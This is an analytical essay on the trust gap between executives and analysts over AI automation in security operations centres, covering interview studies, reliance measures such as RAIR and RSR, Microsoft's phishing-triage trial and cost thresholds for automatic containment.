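An executive might want to keep human approval because it leaves someone who can explain each decision. But an executive whose analysts missed a breach because they were three hours behind would have to explain that too, and might find it easier to defend having bought an automatic system. For an analyst, approving the AI's recommendation can feel safer than rejecting it, because someone else chose the AI. Thurner and colleagues' participants said that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI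 system, and listed this among the causes of over-reliance.

Fear of blame can therefore make people in either role more or less cautious, so it is hard to test as an explanation. We can attribute an executive's preference for more automation to fear of blame for delay, and a preference for less to fear of blame for the system's mistakes. To separate the effect of blame from that of accuracy, a researcher would have to describe the same system to everyone and change only who had approved it. None of the three studies did this.

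The evidence is better that executives worry more about governance, meaning who controls the system, which data it receives and which laws apply. Most of Thurner and colleagues' participants raised concerns of this kind, but the question of who controls the use of language models in the SOC came mainly from CISOs and SOC managers. Managers were also especially worried about careless handling of data. The CISO whose company had already automated triage of impossible-traveller alerts said that employees forwarded company data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

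That CISO used automation enthusiastically but still worried about data, which fits Rapid7's finding that executives worry more than operational managers about how vendors handle data.

Views of the law also varied by location. One analyst in the EU was convinced that no regulations applied, while an engineer there thought the rules could stop language-model automation altogether. Participants in the United States were much less concerned about legal restrictions.

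### Jobs and sales talk

The interviews offer little evidence that fear of losing work to automation explains the trust gap between executives and analysts. Analysts do have reason to fear it, and in Exabeam's survey they were far less likely than executives to expect AI to improve job security. But when Kokulu and colleagues ended each interview by asking whether the SOC had any other problems, people mentioned burnout, inadequate training, office politics and managers without vision, and nobody mentioned losing work to automation. Thurner and colleagues don't list it among the challenges and risks they report either, although one analyst expected colleagues to lose skills as they came to depend on language models.

 

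The analysts' silence about job losses is weak evidence that they don't fear them. Analysts may keep such fears to themselves, the interviewers did not ask about job losses, and the people who agree to talk about language models may be those who expect to benefit from them. An organisation could test the explanation more directly by guaranteeing analysts' jobs for two years and then asking them again which decisions they would delegate. If their answers hardly changed, job fears were not the main obstacle.

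Some analysts think vendors have won over their managers. One told Kokulu and colleagues that automation was becoming a buzzword for vendors, and that many managers considered it more important than the work itself without realising they were getting lower quality. But managers made similar complaints. One criticised companies for spending carelessly to stay at the cutting edge for marketing reasons.

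The seven people in management whom Mink and colleagues interviewed were no easier to impress. One had heard too many vendors claim to have AI, and made the remark that became the paper's title. Another, with 32 years' experience, was wary of letting machine learning respond automatically and wanted a human to be "the final button pusher". A third had yet to find a tool whose alerts staff could act on without investigating them first. Six of the seven were familiar with machine-learning tools, and some spoke about selling to customers, so they knew how vendors present their products.

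Seniority alone, then, doesn't make people believe sales talk. Sales talk may still have more effect on executives who never use the product, but the interviews include hardly anyone like that. Some technical staff also misunderstand language models. One engineer who used them daily admitted to not fully understanding them, and a red teamer said that even technical people expect the models to do things they can't.

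### Who really decides

An analyst and a CISO could agree on how accurate a system is and have equally secure jobs, yet still disagree about whether it should act alone. Two models from economics show why.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate recommends. In a SOC, the CISO has the formal authority to decide when staff may lock accounts. But when someone signs in to an employee's account from Singapore, the analyst who has checked the employee's travel calendar has real authority over that account, because the CISO has never seen the sign-in.

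In the model, the boss and the subordinate each try to find out which option is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E*. If the boss has formal authority, the subordinate's discoveries matter only when the boss finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If the subordinate's preferred option is worth *b* to her, each unit increase in her probability of success is worth (1 − *E*)*b*.

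Now suppose the boss gives her formal authority, so her discoveries always count. If she finds nothing, the boss's choice goes ahead and is worth β*b* to her, where β, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests match. Raising her chance of success is now worth (1 − β*E*)*b*. With invented values of *E* = 0.5 and β = 0.6, her reward for effort is 0.5*b* when the boss has authority and 0.7*b* when she does, which gives her 40% more reason to investigate. The drawback for the boss is that he sometimes gets the option she prefers instead of his own.

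We can extend Aghion and Tirole's reasoning to AI. Analysts have had real authority because nobody above them could look into every alert. An AI system that investigates every alert on the CISO's behalf resembles a boss with a very high *E*. If *E* rises to 0.9 and formal authority stays with the CISO, the analyst's reward for effort falls to 0.1*b*, because her own investigation will rarely change the outcome. Even if her job title and salary stay the same, she loses control to the CISO, because the system handles every alert using settings the CISO approved.

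*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines whether an organisation should give a decision to a person or to an AI. In the model, the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants. But the organisation may also need the person to work out what each option would lead to, and she has less reason to do that if the AI will decide anyway. When her effort is valuable enough, the organisation does better to leave the decision with her. It may also want to invest less in making the AI reliable, because she has little reason to make that effort if the AI is nearly always available to take over.

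In an invented example, an analyst working alone gets 90 out of 100 alerts right, the system alone gets 94, and an analyst who investigates with the system's advice gets 96. A CISO who compares 94 with 90 will let the system decide. If the analyst then stops investigating, the SOC will get 94 right instead of 96. To justify delegation, the system alone has to do better than an analyst using its advice, and testing only the system won't show whether it does.

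This could explain why analysts like software that collects figures but resist software that judges alerts, since they lose no authority when software copies numbers from 20 clients for them. It also fits Thurner and colleagues' observation that managers stressed the value of automation while analysts stressed the need to check results by hand. But the same pattern would appear if analysts knew more about the system's mistakes. The models' explanation is plausible but untested in a SOC, because none of the interviewers measured how much analysts investigated before and after an AI took over a decision.

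### Office workers, cadets and senior officers

If rank itself made people more willing to delegate to AI, we should see the same pattern outside security. Senior people there do at least use AI more. For *AI at Work 2025*, the consulting firm BCG (2025) surveyed more than 10,600 workers in 11 countries and found that more than three-quarters of leaders and managers used generative AI several times a week, compared with 51% of frontline employees. However, BCG sells advice on adopting AI, and the survey question measured use rather than trust. Some frontline workers also have jobs in which a chatbot is little help.

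Even so, frequent use could affect what executives expect from AI in the SOC. The SOC manager who told Thurner and colleagues about skipped reviews thought the habit began in daily life, where people learn to trust language models before using them in security operations. An executive whose AI tool has summarized meetings well for a year may expect a system that locks accounts to work equally well, although the two tasks have little in common.

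The armed forces offer a stricter comparison because rank is explicit and mistakes can kill people. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Paul Lushenko and Rob Sparrow note that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. In the SOC, by contrast, junior staff are assumed to be the sceptics.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested what affects senior officers' trust in AI. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in which officers rated descriptions whose features varied at random, so that he could estimate the effect of each feature separately. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong opponent. Each officer rated nine versions, which differed in nine respects, including the technology's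 purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the rules governing its use. They rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

Officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person, a difference of about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Officers also trusted the shared-control systems more than manually operated ones.

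Civilian deaths affected officers' trust much more than autonomy did. The deadliest version reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the version that killed the fewest civilians, while full autonomy reduced it by 0.09. Trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Full autonomy also reduced trust more when the AI's purpose was to carry out strikes. Executives and analysts may likewise differ over autonomy because they picture different consequences.

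Fear of blame may explain some of the results. Officers trusted AI more when international or American rules governed it than when no rules did, even though the rules gave no information about its accuracy. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. Officers who favoured approval by Congress also tended to trust AI more, though this is a weak correlation, not an experimental effect. Lushenko suggests that political approval may protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong. But the officers' comments point at least as much to a wish to obey the law, so the experiment is better evidence that oversight affects trust than that fear of blame explains why.

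Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks, which he attributes to a strong shared professional culture. Everyone in his sample was a senior officer or close to it, so his results can't be used to compare generals with lieutenants. He also writes that the officers' reluctance to hand decisions over completely matches the findings of his study with Sparrow. If cadets and senior officers both want people to keep some control, higher rank doesn't necessarily bring more enthusiasm for autonomy. His scenario was hypothetical, without the exhaustion and anxiety of a real crisis. Although his stated subject was AI that advises commanders, the scenario was closer to a technology used by troops in the field.

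Knowledge of AI may affect trust more than rank does. Another team surveyed 236 cadets at the West Point military academy in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a chatbot when it was mistaken. West Point had made humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25, which may have contributed to these results. But the academy selects its students carefully, and they differ from the public in age, nationality and other ways, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from teaching.

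The evidence best supports two of the six explanations in the table: people judge AI by the part of its work they see, and executives feel the effects of delay more than analysts do. Governance duties explain why executives are sometimes the more cautious group. There is some support for blame and vendor influence, but less than the people who complain about them suppose. There is almost none for job fears, which researchers have hardly studied.

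Part of the gap may also come from treating approval as a sign of trust. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI technologies they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. Companies face pressures that could have the same effect. An engineer at a large provider of SOC services told Thurner and colleagues that the pressure to adopt language models was immense and that there was no turning back. A CISO under that pressure might approve an AI system because her competitors have one, while privately sharing her analysts' doubts about it.

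## Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust and reliance separately because what people say about an AI system can differ from how they act on it. A CISO, for example, may approve a system she privately doubts. To measure trust, researchers ask people to rate the system. To measure reliance, they record what people do with its output, preferably in cases where the researchers already know the right answer.

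People's reports of how far they rely on an AI system only loosely match how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. Distrust doesn't always lead people to reject advice. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Someone who distrusts a system but checks its advice, finds it correct and follows it will have a low trust score and a high rate of reliance.

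*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Organisations can still use ratings for executives, who seldom handle alerts, so there is little such behaviour to observe.

### Rating trust on a questionnaire

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire on trust in automated systems, which is now the one researchers use most often for trust in AI. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, researchers subtract each unfavourable rating from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then average all 12.

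The questionnaire became popular even though Jian and colleagues tested it very little. It meets only 6 of the 13 guidelines in George Mason University's online database of questionnaires for research on robots (2025). Jian and colleagues did not define trust, and they did not report whether the statements gave consistent results or measured trust at all. They tested single words on people but did not explain how they got from those words to the whole statements in the final questionnaire.

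Later researchers have filled some of these gaps, but they disagree about the single score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single score fitted their answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. The difference could matter in a SOC, where an analyst might be confident that the system recognises stolen accounts but wary of letting it lock them. If she rates every statement 5, her single score is 4.2, almost the same as the 4.0 of a colleague with no opinion who rates everything 4.

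McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found that the favourable and unfavourable statements formed two groups. They could not rule out that this split was only a reaction to the negative wording, and concluded that the overall score was fit to use.

Two of the statements are awkward for SOC staff. An analyst could read "The system provides security" as a description of what the product is for. An analyst who knows the system's faults well would agree with "I am familiar with the system", which raises their score. That statement also had the weakest connection with the rest of the questionnaire in McGrath and colleagues' studies. Rewording the statements may stop the questionnaire from working as intended. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of studies reword them, and few of those studies check that the new version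 still works.

Twelve statements are also too many for people to rate every week. McGrath and colleagues cut them to three, with the name of the system filled in: "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". They tested the short version on people who had read about an AI assistant that once recommended either a good phone plan or a poor one. The average score was 5.22 after the good recommendation and 2.66 after the poor one. The gap was smaller on the full questionnaire (5.05 and 3.45). The short version also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant, but nobody in these studies had to follow it.

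For a SOC the three statements are probably enough, as long as they refer to one function, such as triage of reported emails. To measure distrust as well, it could add "I am wary of the system" and report that rating separately. But a score of 5.2 may be too much trust in one system and too little in another, and it doesn't show which errors people will let through.

### Reliance when the system is right and when it is wrong

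An analyst who agrees with the system on 90% of alerts may be accepting its verdicts without checking them, or she may be reaching the same correct answers by herself. To tell which, we need to measure how often she agrees when the system is right, how often she agrees when it is wrong, and how often people reach the same answers without seeing its verdict. If 60% of analysts who see a wrong verdict agree with it, but 50% make the same mistake without seeing it, the verdict accounts for only 10 percentage points.

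A single combined figure for appropriate decisions can hide the most important errors, such as following wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but people still overrode wrong advice in only about 38–40% of trials.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed a way to measure reliance without a comparison group. Each person judges a case, sees the AI's advice and then judges the case again. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this approach. The table applies it to invented counts for an analyst who judges 100 alerts.

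| First judgement | System's verdict | Final judgement | Alerts | How Schemmer and colleagues class it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 65 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Not counted |

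Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first judgement agrees with the AI's advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They then calculate two ratios.

Relative AI reliance: RAIR = ΣCAIR / ΣCA

Relative self-reliance: RSR = ΣCSR / ΣIA

Each term is 1 or 0 for each case, and Σ sums it over all cases. CA is 1 if the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and CAIR is 1 if she then switched to the right answer. IA is 1 if she was right at first and the advice was wrong, and CSR is 1 if she then kept her right answer. In the example, RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, and RSR is 7/10, or 70%.

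An older method, which counts only final judgements, gives a very different impression of the same analyst. She rejected 8 of the 85 right verdicts, so her under-reliance seems to be only 9%. But she already had the right answer in 65 of those 85 cases. In the other 20, where she needed the system's help, she refused it 40% of the time. The older method also makes her over-reliance look worse than it is. She ended up agreeing with 8 of the 15 wrong verdicts, or 53%, but she had made five of those eight mistakes before seeing the verdict.

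The ratios also show whether the analyst and the system do better together than separately. She was right about 75 alerts on her own and 84 with the system's help, while the system alone was right about 85. Her involvement therefore made the result slightly worse. The combination beats the system alone only if the errors she catches outnumber the good advice she rejects:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

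Here IA and CA are total counts, so the left side is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the right side is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The combination beats the analyst alone if the mistakes she corrects (RAIR × CA = 12) outnumber the right answers she abandons ((1 − RSR) × IA = 3).

Both ratios are needed because it's easy to score well on just one. An analyst who always ignores the system has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, and one who always follows its advice has the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so a researcher who reported only one ratio would have missed the other change.

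In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Among people who saw the advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. This means that they switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They hardly distinguished good advice from bad, and were simply reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

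People who saw explanations had a higher RAIR, at 38.9%, than those who didn't, but their trust was about the same, at 4.40 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.45. The higher RAIR was the only change in behaviour the experiment found, and a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected it. Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow both good and bad advice, but these links were weak.

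Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of asking for a first judgement. People who have already judged a case may be less likely to accept bad advice, but they may also cling to their first answer. A tired analyst who sees the AI's verdict as soon as she opens the alert could behave differently. A randomised trial with a control group avoids this problem, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

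### Microsoft's phishing trial

Most experiments on reliance are a poor guide to security operations centers (SOCs), since 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, studied 167 security analysts doing a security task. Microsoft sells the agent, which uses AI to sort the emails that employees report as suspicious.

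Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, lists of links and other files, and could not go back to change an answer. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- the control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI
- the "aware" group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged as malicious first
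- the "blind" group (59 analysts) saw the emails sorted in the same way, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of the 93 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would react. He reversed some verdicts and replaced their explanations. For example, he gave a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. The other 23 verdicts were correct.

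The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often people would have agreed anyway. The p-value is the probability of a difference between the groups at least this large if the verdicts had no effect.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed | Difference in points | p-value |
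|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% | 6 | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 86% | 65% | 21 | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% | 6 | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% | 29 | 0.001 |

In the third row, more than half of the aware group agreed when the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, but almost as many analysts in the control group made the same mistake by themselves. Without the control group, this result would look like serious over-reliance. The clear effects are in the second and fourth rows, where analysts were much more likely to agree when the agent called an email harmless, whether it was right or wrong.

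### Whether the extra agreement did harm

The agent cleared 20 of each analyst's 25 emails. Of those 20, 19 were harmless and one was malicious. The control group wrongly called 35% of the harmless ones malicious, or 6.65 out of 19, compared with 14%, or 2.66, in the aware group. The verdicts therefore prevented about four false alarms per analyst. For the malicious email, the chance of a miss rose from 0.17 to 0.46, which is 0.29 more misses per analyst.

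Dividing 4 by 0.29 gives about 14, so the added agreement does harm only if a missed phishing email is worse than about 14 false alarms. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to clear up, 14 of them take 2 hours and 20 minutes. Many missed phishing emails do less harm than that lost time because nobody clicks on them, but one that gives a thief the finance director's password does far more. The SOC therefore has to estimate the average harm from a missed email.

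The analysts in the trial had good reason to agree with the agent. Bono told the aware group that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, which was true of the emails they saw. He awarded four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, so calling an email malicious earned more points on average only if the chance that it was malicious was above 20%. An analyst who believed the 95% figure would start with a 5% chance that an email the agent had cleared was malicious, and would need strong evidence of her own to overrule it. Under this scoring, the aware group gained about 4 points per analyst from fewer false alarms and lost about 1.2 from extra misses. Bono also rewarded speed, which made checking less attractive.

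The threshold of 14 is a rough estimate. Each analyst saw one wrongly cleared email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts missing it in the aware group and about 9 of 52 in the control group. The 29-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 9 to 32, even if the saving of four false alarms were exact.

Whether the extra agreement does harm also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If only one in 100 cleared emails were malicious, instead of one in 20, and analysts behaved the same way, a miss would have to be more than about 72 times as bad as a false alarm for the extra agreement to do harm. If one in ten were malicious, the threshold would be about 6.5 times.

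### Weaknesses of the trial

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure uses the agent's perfect record on the 93 emails and assumes that analysts look only at emails it has flagged. If the agent had 80% precision and recall, and 20% of the emails were malicious, the figure would fall to 3.1. Bono says that 80% is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples.

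Bono claims in his abstract that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". His evidence is that the differences in the first and third rows of the table were not statistically significant, but that doesn't show they were zero. For wrongly flagged emails, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the agent's verdict could have made analysts anywhere from 13 points less likely to 25 points more likely to accept a wrong verdict. In his discussion, Bono says that analysts don't simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts, without limiting this to malicious ones. The result for cleared emails makes that broader claim hard to accept.

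He also points out that the aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did. The units in his table of times are inconsistent. Every column is labelled as seconds per email, but the aware group's entries are 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the full set. These make sense if the first two are minutes per email and the last is total minutes, since five emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 at 1.8 add up to 50.

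Even with the units corrected, the extra time may not reflect greater care. The aware group saw most of its malicious emails at the start, when people are still learning the task, while the control group saw them at random points. The sorted order could also explain some of the extra misses, because an analyst who has just cleared ten harmless emails may expect the next to be harmless too. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's tables of times and agreement omit that group.

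The trial lasted less than an hour for most analysts, and Bono excluded 13 responses that scored under 40%. The analysts in the aware group were using the agent for the first time, and Bono had told them how accurate it was, so their behaviour can't show what happens after six months of mostly correct verdicts. The finding about missed emails also rests on only ten emails with reversed verdicts. The trial is still the best evidence available on how security analysts react to an AI's mistakes, and the rise in misses is too large to attribute to chance.

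Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts normally don't see them. Bono argues that showing them would bring little benefit because analysts would probably agree with the agent. But the aware group caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, all of which the SOC would miss if nobody reviewed them. Reviewing 20 emails to catch about half an attack on average may be a poor use of an analyst's time, but that depends on how much harm a missed attack does, which the trial didn't measure.

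### Running a test in a SOC

A SOC can run a smaller version of this test on its own staff. The organiser should start with one decision, such as whether an impossible-traveller alert indicates a stolen account, and collect closed cases in which investigators established the answer. Some of these should be cases the system got wrong, with its original explanation attached. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, because the explanation attached to an invented mistake may lack the clues that would reveal a real one. If the system has made too few mistakes, the organiser can reverse some verdicts, as Bono did.

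The organiser then removes identifying details, updates the dates and mixes the cases into the normal queue. Each case needs a hidden tag that prevents real accounts from being locked, and someone outside the shift should hold the list of test cases so that nobody escalates an old incident to the CISO. The organiser should never reverse the verdict on a live alert, because an analyst who followed the reversed verdict could let a real attacker through. It is fair to tell analysts that tests will take place, but not which alerts are tests. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful, so the organiser should treat the error rates as optimistic.

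To measure reliance, the software should show each planted alert in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- without the system's verdict
- with the verdict hidden until the analyst has recorded a first judgement
- with the verdict visible from the start, as in normal work.

Alerts without a verdict serve as the control group, showing how analysts perform alone. The RAIR and RSR are calculated from alerts with a delayed verdict. Comparing final answers under the delayed and normal displays shows whether asking for a first judgement changed analysts' behaviour. The organiser should also record how long each decision took.

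A small SOC will need time to measure how often its analysts accept wrong verdicts. If 12 analysts each see one wrong verdict under the normal display, the margin of error on the share they accept is about 28 points. With five each, it falls to about 13, or somewhat more, because answers from the same analyst tend to be alike. It's better to spread the planted cases over several months, because analysts who saw all five in one morning would soon notice that the system had become unreliable and start checking everything.

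The report to managers should give the counts for each kind of error separately, along with the break-even calculation. "Analysts accepted 24 of 60 wrong verdicts, compared with 10 of 60 similar mistakes without the system" is much more useful than a reliance score. The organiser should not pass individual results to line managers, because an analyst who thinks the test will affect her appraisal may reject every verdict she is unsure about. She would then look independent, and the organiser would learn nothing about her usual work.

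### Comparing predictions with results

Executives can't meaningfully take this test because classifying alerts isn't their job. The survey already asks everyone to guess how many flagged alerts were harmless. To compare executives with analysts, the organiser can ask both groups for two more predictions.

The correct figure for the system's accuracy has to come from a random sample of its real verdicts that someone has investigated fully. The planted cases can't supply it, because the organiser chose how many of those verdicts were wrong, but they do show how many wrong verdicts the analysts catch. The results might look like this, with invented figures.

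| Question | Executives' median guess | Analysts' median guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100 alerts the system flags, how many are harmless? | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Of 100 alerts it clears, how many are real attacks? | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Of 100 wrong verdicts, how many do our analysts catch? | 90 | 80 | 55 |

In this organisation, executives trust the system's flags too much and analysts trust them too little. Both groups are too confident about the alerts the system clears. A trust survey would have revealed their disagreement over flags but not their shared overconfidence about cleared alerts.

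The organiser should look at individual guesses as well as the median. If one executive guesses 0 and another guesses 30 when the answer is 15, the median is exactly right although both are far off. It also helps to ask about several kinds of alert. Suppose 5% of malware flags, 20% of phishing flags and 65% of impossible travel flags are harmless. An analyst who guesses 30% for all three has the right average, but she will check malware alerts too much and travel alerts too little. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution.

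Analysts should also predict their own accuracy without the system. People who misjudge their own ability rely on AI badly, even if they judge the AI correctly. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial that corrected people's view of their own performance helped those who had overestimated themselves to rely on the AI more appropriately, but it could make reliance worse for those who had underestimated themselves. An organisation that shows analysts their scores should therefore repeat the test afterwards to check whether the feedback helped.

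The prediction about wrong verdicts matters most for executives, because many accept a system only if an analyst approves its actions. In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught 46% of its false positives and 54% of the malicious emails it had cleared. A CISO who expects her analysts to catch 90% should test this before relying on their approval to prevent mistakes.

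## Choosing which decisions to delegate

To choose which decisions to delegate, a CISO needs to know how often the system and her analysts are wrong, how much harm a wrong containment would do, and what the organisation would lose if a real attack continues until a person responds. Error rates alone aren't enough, because a system whose flags are wrong one time in ten may be good enough to lock an ordinary employee's account but far too unreliable to disconnect the payroll server.

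### The threshold rule

Suppose the system flags an alert and can either contain the suspected attack at once or leave it to an analyst. The better choice depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the alert is a real attack
- *L*, the average loss from a real attack while it waits for a person to review it
- *F*, the cost of containing something harmless.

Acting at once costs money only if the alert is harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Waiting costs money only if the attack is real, so the average cost is *pL*. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

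(1 − *p*)*F* < *pL*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *L*), and dividing by *F* + *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*)

The impossible-traveller alert can serve as an example, with invented costs. If the system locks out an honest employee, she loses 40 minutes' work and an analyst has to release her account, which together cost about $200. If the system leaves the account unlocked and the sign-in is a theft, the thief can use the mailbox for 90 minutes before an analyst opens the alert. If one in twenty thieves gets a fraudulent payment of $100,000 through in that time and the rest get nothing, the average loss is $5,000. The system should therefore lock the account when the probability of theft is above 200/5,200, or about 4%, even if the sign-in is probably honest, because 25 needless lockouts cost as much as one theft left alone for 90 minutes.

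Now suppose the system sees suspicious commands on the production database that handles the company's orders. Isolating the database stops sales, so *F* is $50,000. A manager on call can look at the alert within minutes, so *L* is only $20,000, although the theft of all the data would cost the company far more. The threshold is 50,000/70,000, or about 71%. If both alerts had a 60% chance of being real, the system should lock the account but let the manager decide whether to isolate the database.

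Counting the whole cost of an attack overestimates *L*. Arctic Wolf (2026), a security company, reports that 48% of organisations that had a significant incident lost productivity for two weeks or more, but some of that damage would have happened even if software had contained the attack at once. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix, in which respondents said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Automatic containment could save some of the eight hours of response time, but it can't start until the incident has been detected.

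*L* also depends on how quickly analysts open alerts. If losses grew steadily, an analyst who opened the alert after 5 minutes instead of 90 would cut *L* to about $280 and raise the threshold to 42%. A company with quick analysts therefore has less reason to let the system lock accounts, and a company with one analyst on call at night may want automatic locks only during those hours.

### Adding the analyst's time and mistakes

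So far we have assumed that the analyst costs nothing and makes no mistakes. Real analysts make many mistakes, as the control group in Microsoft's phishing trial did.

Let *c* be the cost of a review, *m* the share of real attacks the analyst misses, *w* the share of harmless alerts she wrongly contains, and *M* the loss from an attack that nobody contains. A real attack that goes to her then costs *K* = (1 − *m*)*L* + *mM* on average, and leaving the alert to her costs

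*c* + *pK* + (1 − *p*)*wF*

A system that acts alone, with no review, still costs (1 − *p*)*F*. It is cheaper when

*p* > [(1 − *w*)*F* − *c*] / [(1 − *w*)*F* + *K*]

Suppose the analyst gets 10% of each kind of alert wrong. For the account, if a review costs $20 and a missed theft costs $50,000, *K* is $9,500 and the threshold falls from 4% to 1.7%. For the database, if a review costs $100 and a missed attack costs $200,000, *K* is $38,000 and the threshold falls from 71% to 54%. In both cases, the analyst's missed attacks lower the threshold much more than the cost of her time does.

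But removing the review also makes the system's mistakes last longer, because an honest employee stays locked out until she phones for help. If this triples the cost of a wrong automatic lock to $600, the threshold for the account rises to 5.6%, higher than the simple rule gave.

If the system locks the account first and an analyst reviews the lock afterwards, the organisation pays for her time and bears most of her mistakes either way, so the threshold stays close to 4%. The simple rule therefore works well when people review every action and can undo it, but poorly when the system acts alone.

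The same costs apply to closing alerts, the decision that SOCs delegate to software most often and probably discuss least. Closing an alert unread costs *pM* on average. With the figures for the account, a review is worth its cost only if the chance of theft is above about 0.1%. The system should close alerts below that level, send those between 0.1% and 4% to an analyst, and lock the account above 4%. At the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, where about 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks, the average alert would not be worth opening at these costs.

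### Doubts about the system and doubts about costs

People often weigh costs differently from the organisation they work for. Suppose an analyst expects the finance team to blame her for every wrong lockout, and so multiplies *F* by ten. Her threshold is then 2,000/7,000, or about 29%. The table compares her with two colleagues when the system estimates a 15% chance of theft.

| Person | Chance of theft, in this person's view | Cost of a wrong lock, in this person's view | Threshold | Choice |
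|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISO | 15% | $200 | 4% | Lock |
| Analyst who fears blame | 15% | $2,000 | 29% | Wait |
| Analyst who doubts the system | 2% | $200 | 4% | Wait |

Both analysts would tell a pollster that they don't want the AI to lock this account. Evidence of the system's accuracy might persuade the analyst who doubts it, but it wouldn't change the mind of the one who fears blame, because she already accepts the 15% figure. She needs the CISO to promise that nobody will blame her for a wrong lock if it followed the agreed threshold.

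Executives can have the opposite bias. Help Net Security reports that 69% of CISOs in the Trellix survey worried about their own liability. A CISO who multiplied *L* by five because of this worry would lock the account at a 0.8% chance of theft.

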